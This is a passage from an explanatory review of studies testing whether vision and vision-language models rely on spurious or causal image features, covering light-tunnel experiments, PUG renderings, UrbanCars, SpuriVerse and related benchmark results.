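- **CITRIS** used sequences of images, with a record of which factor the researchers had changed at each step. The dimensions it assigned to each factor explained on average only 9% of that factor's variance on real images and 12% on simulated ones.

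Contrastive learning succeeded on synthetic images, but that success did not carry over to real ones. The researchers blame noise, because the method assumes that the same factors always give the same image, while the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own errors.

The other two methods did about as badly on simulated images as on real ones, so the difference between the two can't explain their failure. Gamella and colleagues had first checked that their code worked on synthetic data like that in the original papers. The methods' success on the original papers' synthetic images therefore did not carry over even to the simulator's images.

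The researchers expect a method that fails in the tunnel to fail in more complicated settings too. This is convincing for sensitivity to noise, because every camera produces noise. It is less convincing for the filter angles, which affect the image in an unusual way. The researchers suspect this is why the multiview method missed them, and a factor such as an object's position might be easier to find. They also can't rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped. For CITRIS, they left out a step from the original work that uses the true factor values to choose among trained models.

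*CDFM* (2026) reports that a model trained only on synthetic data to infer causal graphs did well on measurements from the same tunnel. But the model received the variables as a table of numbers, so it did not have to find them in an image.

### Realistic images from a game engine

Another response to doubts about rendering is to make it more lifelike. *PUG* (2023), from Meta and two institutions in Montreal, used the Unreal Engine, which video-game studios use. One of its datasets has 88,328 images of objects from 151 ImageNet classes and varies a single factor at a time. The table shows the accuracy of four networks in percent:

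| Network | ImageNet photographs | Background varied | Size varied | Texture varied | Light varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 83.6 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 84.3 | 26.6 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 29.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 |

Across the networks in the study, accuracy on photographs had no significant relationship with accuracy on the rendered images. The table does not show how much each network relied on the background, because drops such as Swin's, from 83.6% to 42.0%, include the effects of every difference between the photographs and the renderings. Comparing the same rendered object on different backgrounds would isolate the background's effect.

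A second PUG dataset has 215,040 images, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds recognised animals on the other 14 with 80% accuracy. Adding training images of some animals on all 64 backgrounds made it worse at recognising the remaining animals on those 14. Confounding is a likely reason, because the 14 backgrounds then appeared in training only with certain animals and so helped to predict them. With textures, however, including ten animals in every texture during training helped.

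PUG also tested whether models that match images with text can tell left from right. Given a picture of two animals, ten models had to choose between the correct caption and one with the animals swapped. They scored between 53% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning CLIP on about 250,000 other PUG images raised its average score by 8 points on an older benchmark of relations and word order, but did not improve its score on the swapped captions. Earlier work had found that the older benchmark can mostly be solved without the images.

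These results describe models from 2023 or earlier, and there seem to be no published PUG scores for the models of late 2026. Newer work confirms that findings can change as images become more realistic. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) searched the internal features of vision models for a plane that tracks the direction of view. The results for rendered spheres held when one factor varied at a time, but the plane became weaker in PixArt-α, an image generator, when shape, colour, floor and light all varied. With scans of real objects, no model had a plane that the objects shared.

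### Models whose training data nobody designed

In the experiments with textures and watermarks, researchers set the match rate in the training images and could measure how a network's reliance changed with it. Large vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text from the web. Nobody chose which features occur together in these collections or could count every pair. A tester can still change an image and measure the response, but can't tell how strong the correlation was in training and may not think of the right feature to change. As *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes, most search methods look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a defined task, so someone must define the task first.

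One option is to test features that people already suspect models rely on. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models on UrbanCars, where each image shows a city or country car pasted onto a city or country background beside a matching or conflicting object. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86%, 74% and 31% on their worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object.

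Parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score. Training set size had correlations of 0.59 and 0.41, respectively. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 79% on UrbanCars, compared with 54% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the models also differed in design. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

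Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes instead of a list of suspects:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these to a spurious feature, and people agreed in 194 cases. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer "rainy" although the sun is shining.
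3. For each case, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

Step 4 is a noisy emulated intervention. If a feature had no effect and a model were right half the time, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 in 10 about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would pass about 35% of the time. The actual pass rate was 64%, so most of the passing cases are probably genuine, but some may be due to chance.

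The 15 models scored between 15% and 38% on the 124 original photographs, below the 41% expected from guessing. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, they scored 64% to 85%. Part of this gap comes from how the photographs were selected. GPT-4o got every one of them wrong, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated pictures with the misleading feature are a somewhat fairer test, and the best score on them was 51%.

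Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models and tested them on kinds of misleading feature that were new to them. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Fine-tuning images | Misleading photographs, Llama | Misleading photographs, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Misleading photographs | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
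| Generated misleading images | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary ones | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Training on generated images had a large effect on the models' results on real photographs, although each test used only about 25 photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to ignore shortcuts and consider the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had relied on shortcuts there. A simpler possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid tempting answers, since these are always wrong in the misleading images. This would also help with new misleading images and hurt accuracy on ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on generated images both with and without the misleading feature would help distinguish the two explanations.

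There seem to be no SpuriVerse results for the models of late 2026 either, but related tests exist. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (May 2025) reported that five models counted the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals correctly only 2% of the time. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models fail because they can't count or because they ignore the image. They put 16 worked examples in the prompt, some with ordinary images and some with altered ones. Averaged over five tasks, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27 points on altered images and by 3 on ordinary ones.

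The model therefore had much of the necessary ability already. Its accuracy on ordinary images did not fall, so it did not simply learn to reject the expected answer. Counting is a partial exception, where accuracy rose by 29 points on altered images but fell by 6 on ordinary ones. The result also means that what such a model relies on depends on the prompt, so a report should describe the prompt as well as the images.

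Current models still make many visual errors. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% on intuitive visual reasoning, while people scored 93.1%. But an overall score like this does not show which features caused the model's errors.

### Is a causal image dataset possible?

In *Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data* (2022), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued that a truly causal image dataset seemed out of reach. Such a dataset would need ordinary images, images from interventions, and counterfactual versions of particular images.

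There were three obstacles to making controlled edits to photographs. First, an instruction such as "spread the bird's wings" does not specify how far or at what angle. Second, it was unclear what should count as "the same image" after an edit. When a photograph of a cake was edited to show a pistachio cake, one version kept the plate and viewpoint but hardly looked like pistachio, while another had pieces of pistachio on top but different dishes. Third, making enough images required either manual editing or a separate round of fine-tuning for every change.

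Designed datasets avoid the first two obstacles by definition. In a rendering program, the spread of a wing is a number, and "the same image" means one made with the same saved noise. CausalCircuit included before-and-after pairs in 2022, and Chen and colleagues let users of CausalVerse change the causal links themselves. Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle for rendered images, since PUG's 215,040 animal pictures took about an hour on 64 graphics processors.

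The argument is now weaker for natural photographs, but it still partly holds. Editors such as Flux2 no longer need fine-tuning for every change, but they still make mistakes, as Klotz and colleagues' bird pairs showed. No editor can recover the noise behind a photograph, so someone still has to decide what should count as the same. Even the light tunnel provides interventions but no exact counterfactuals, because researchers can turn a filter and take another picture but can't reproduce the lamp's flicker.
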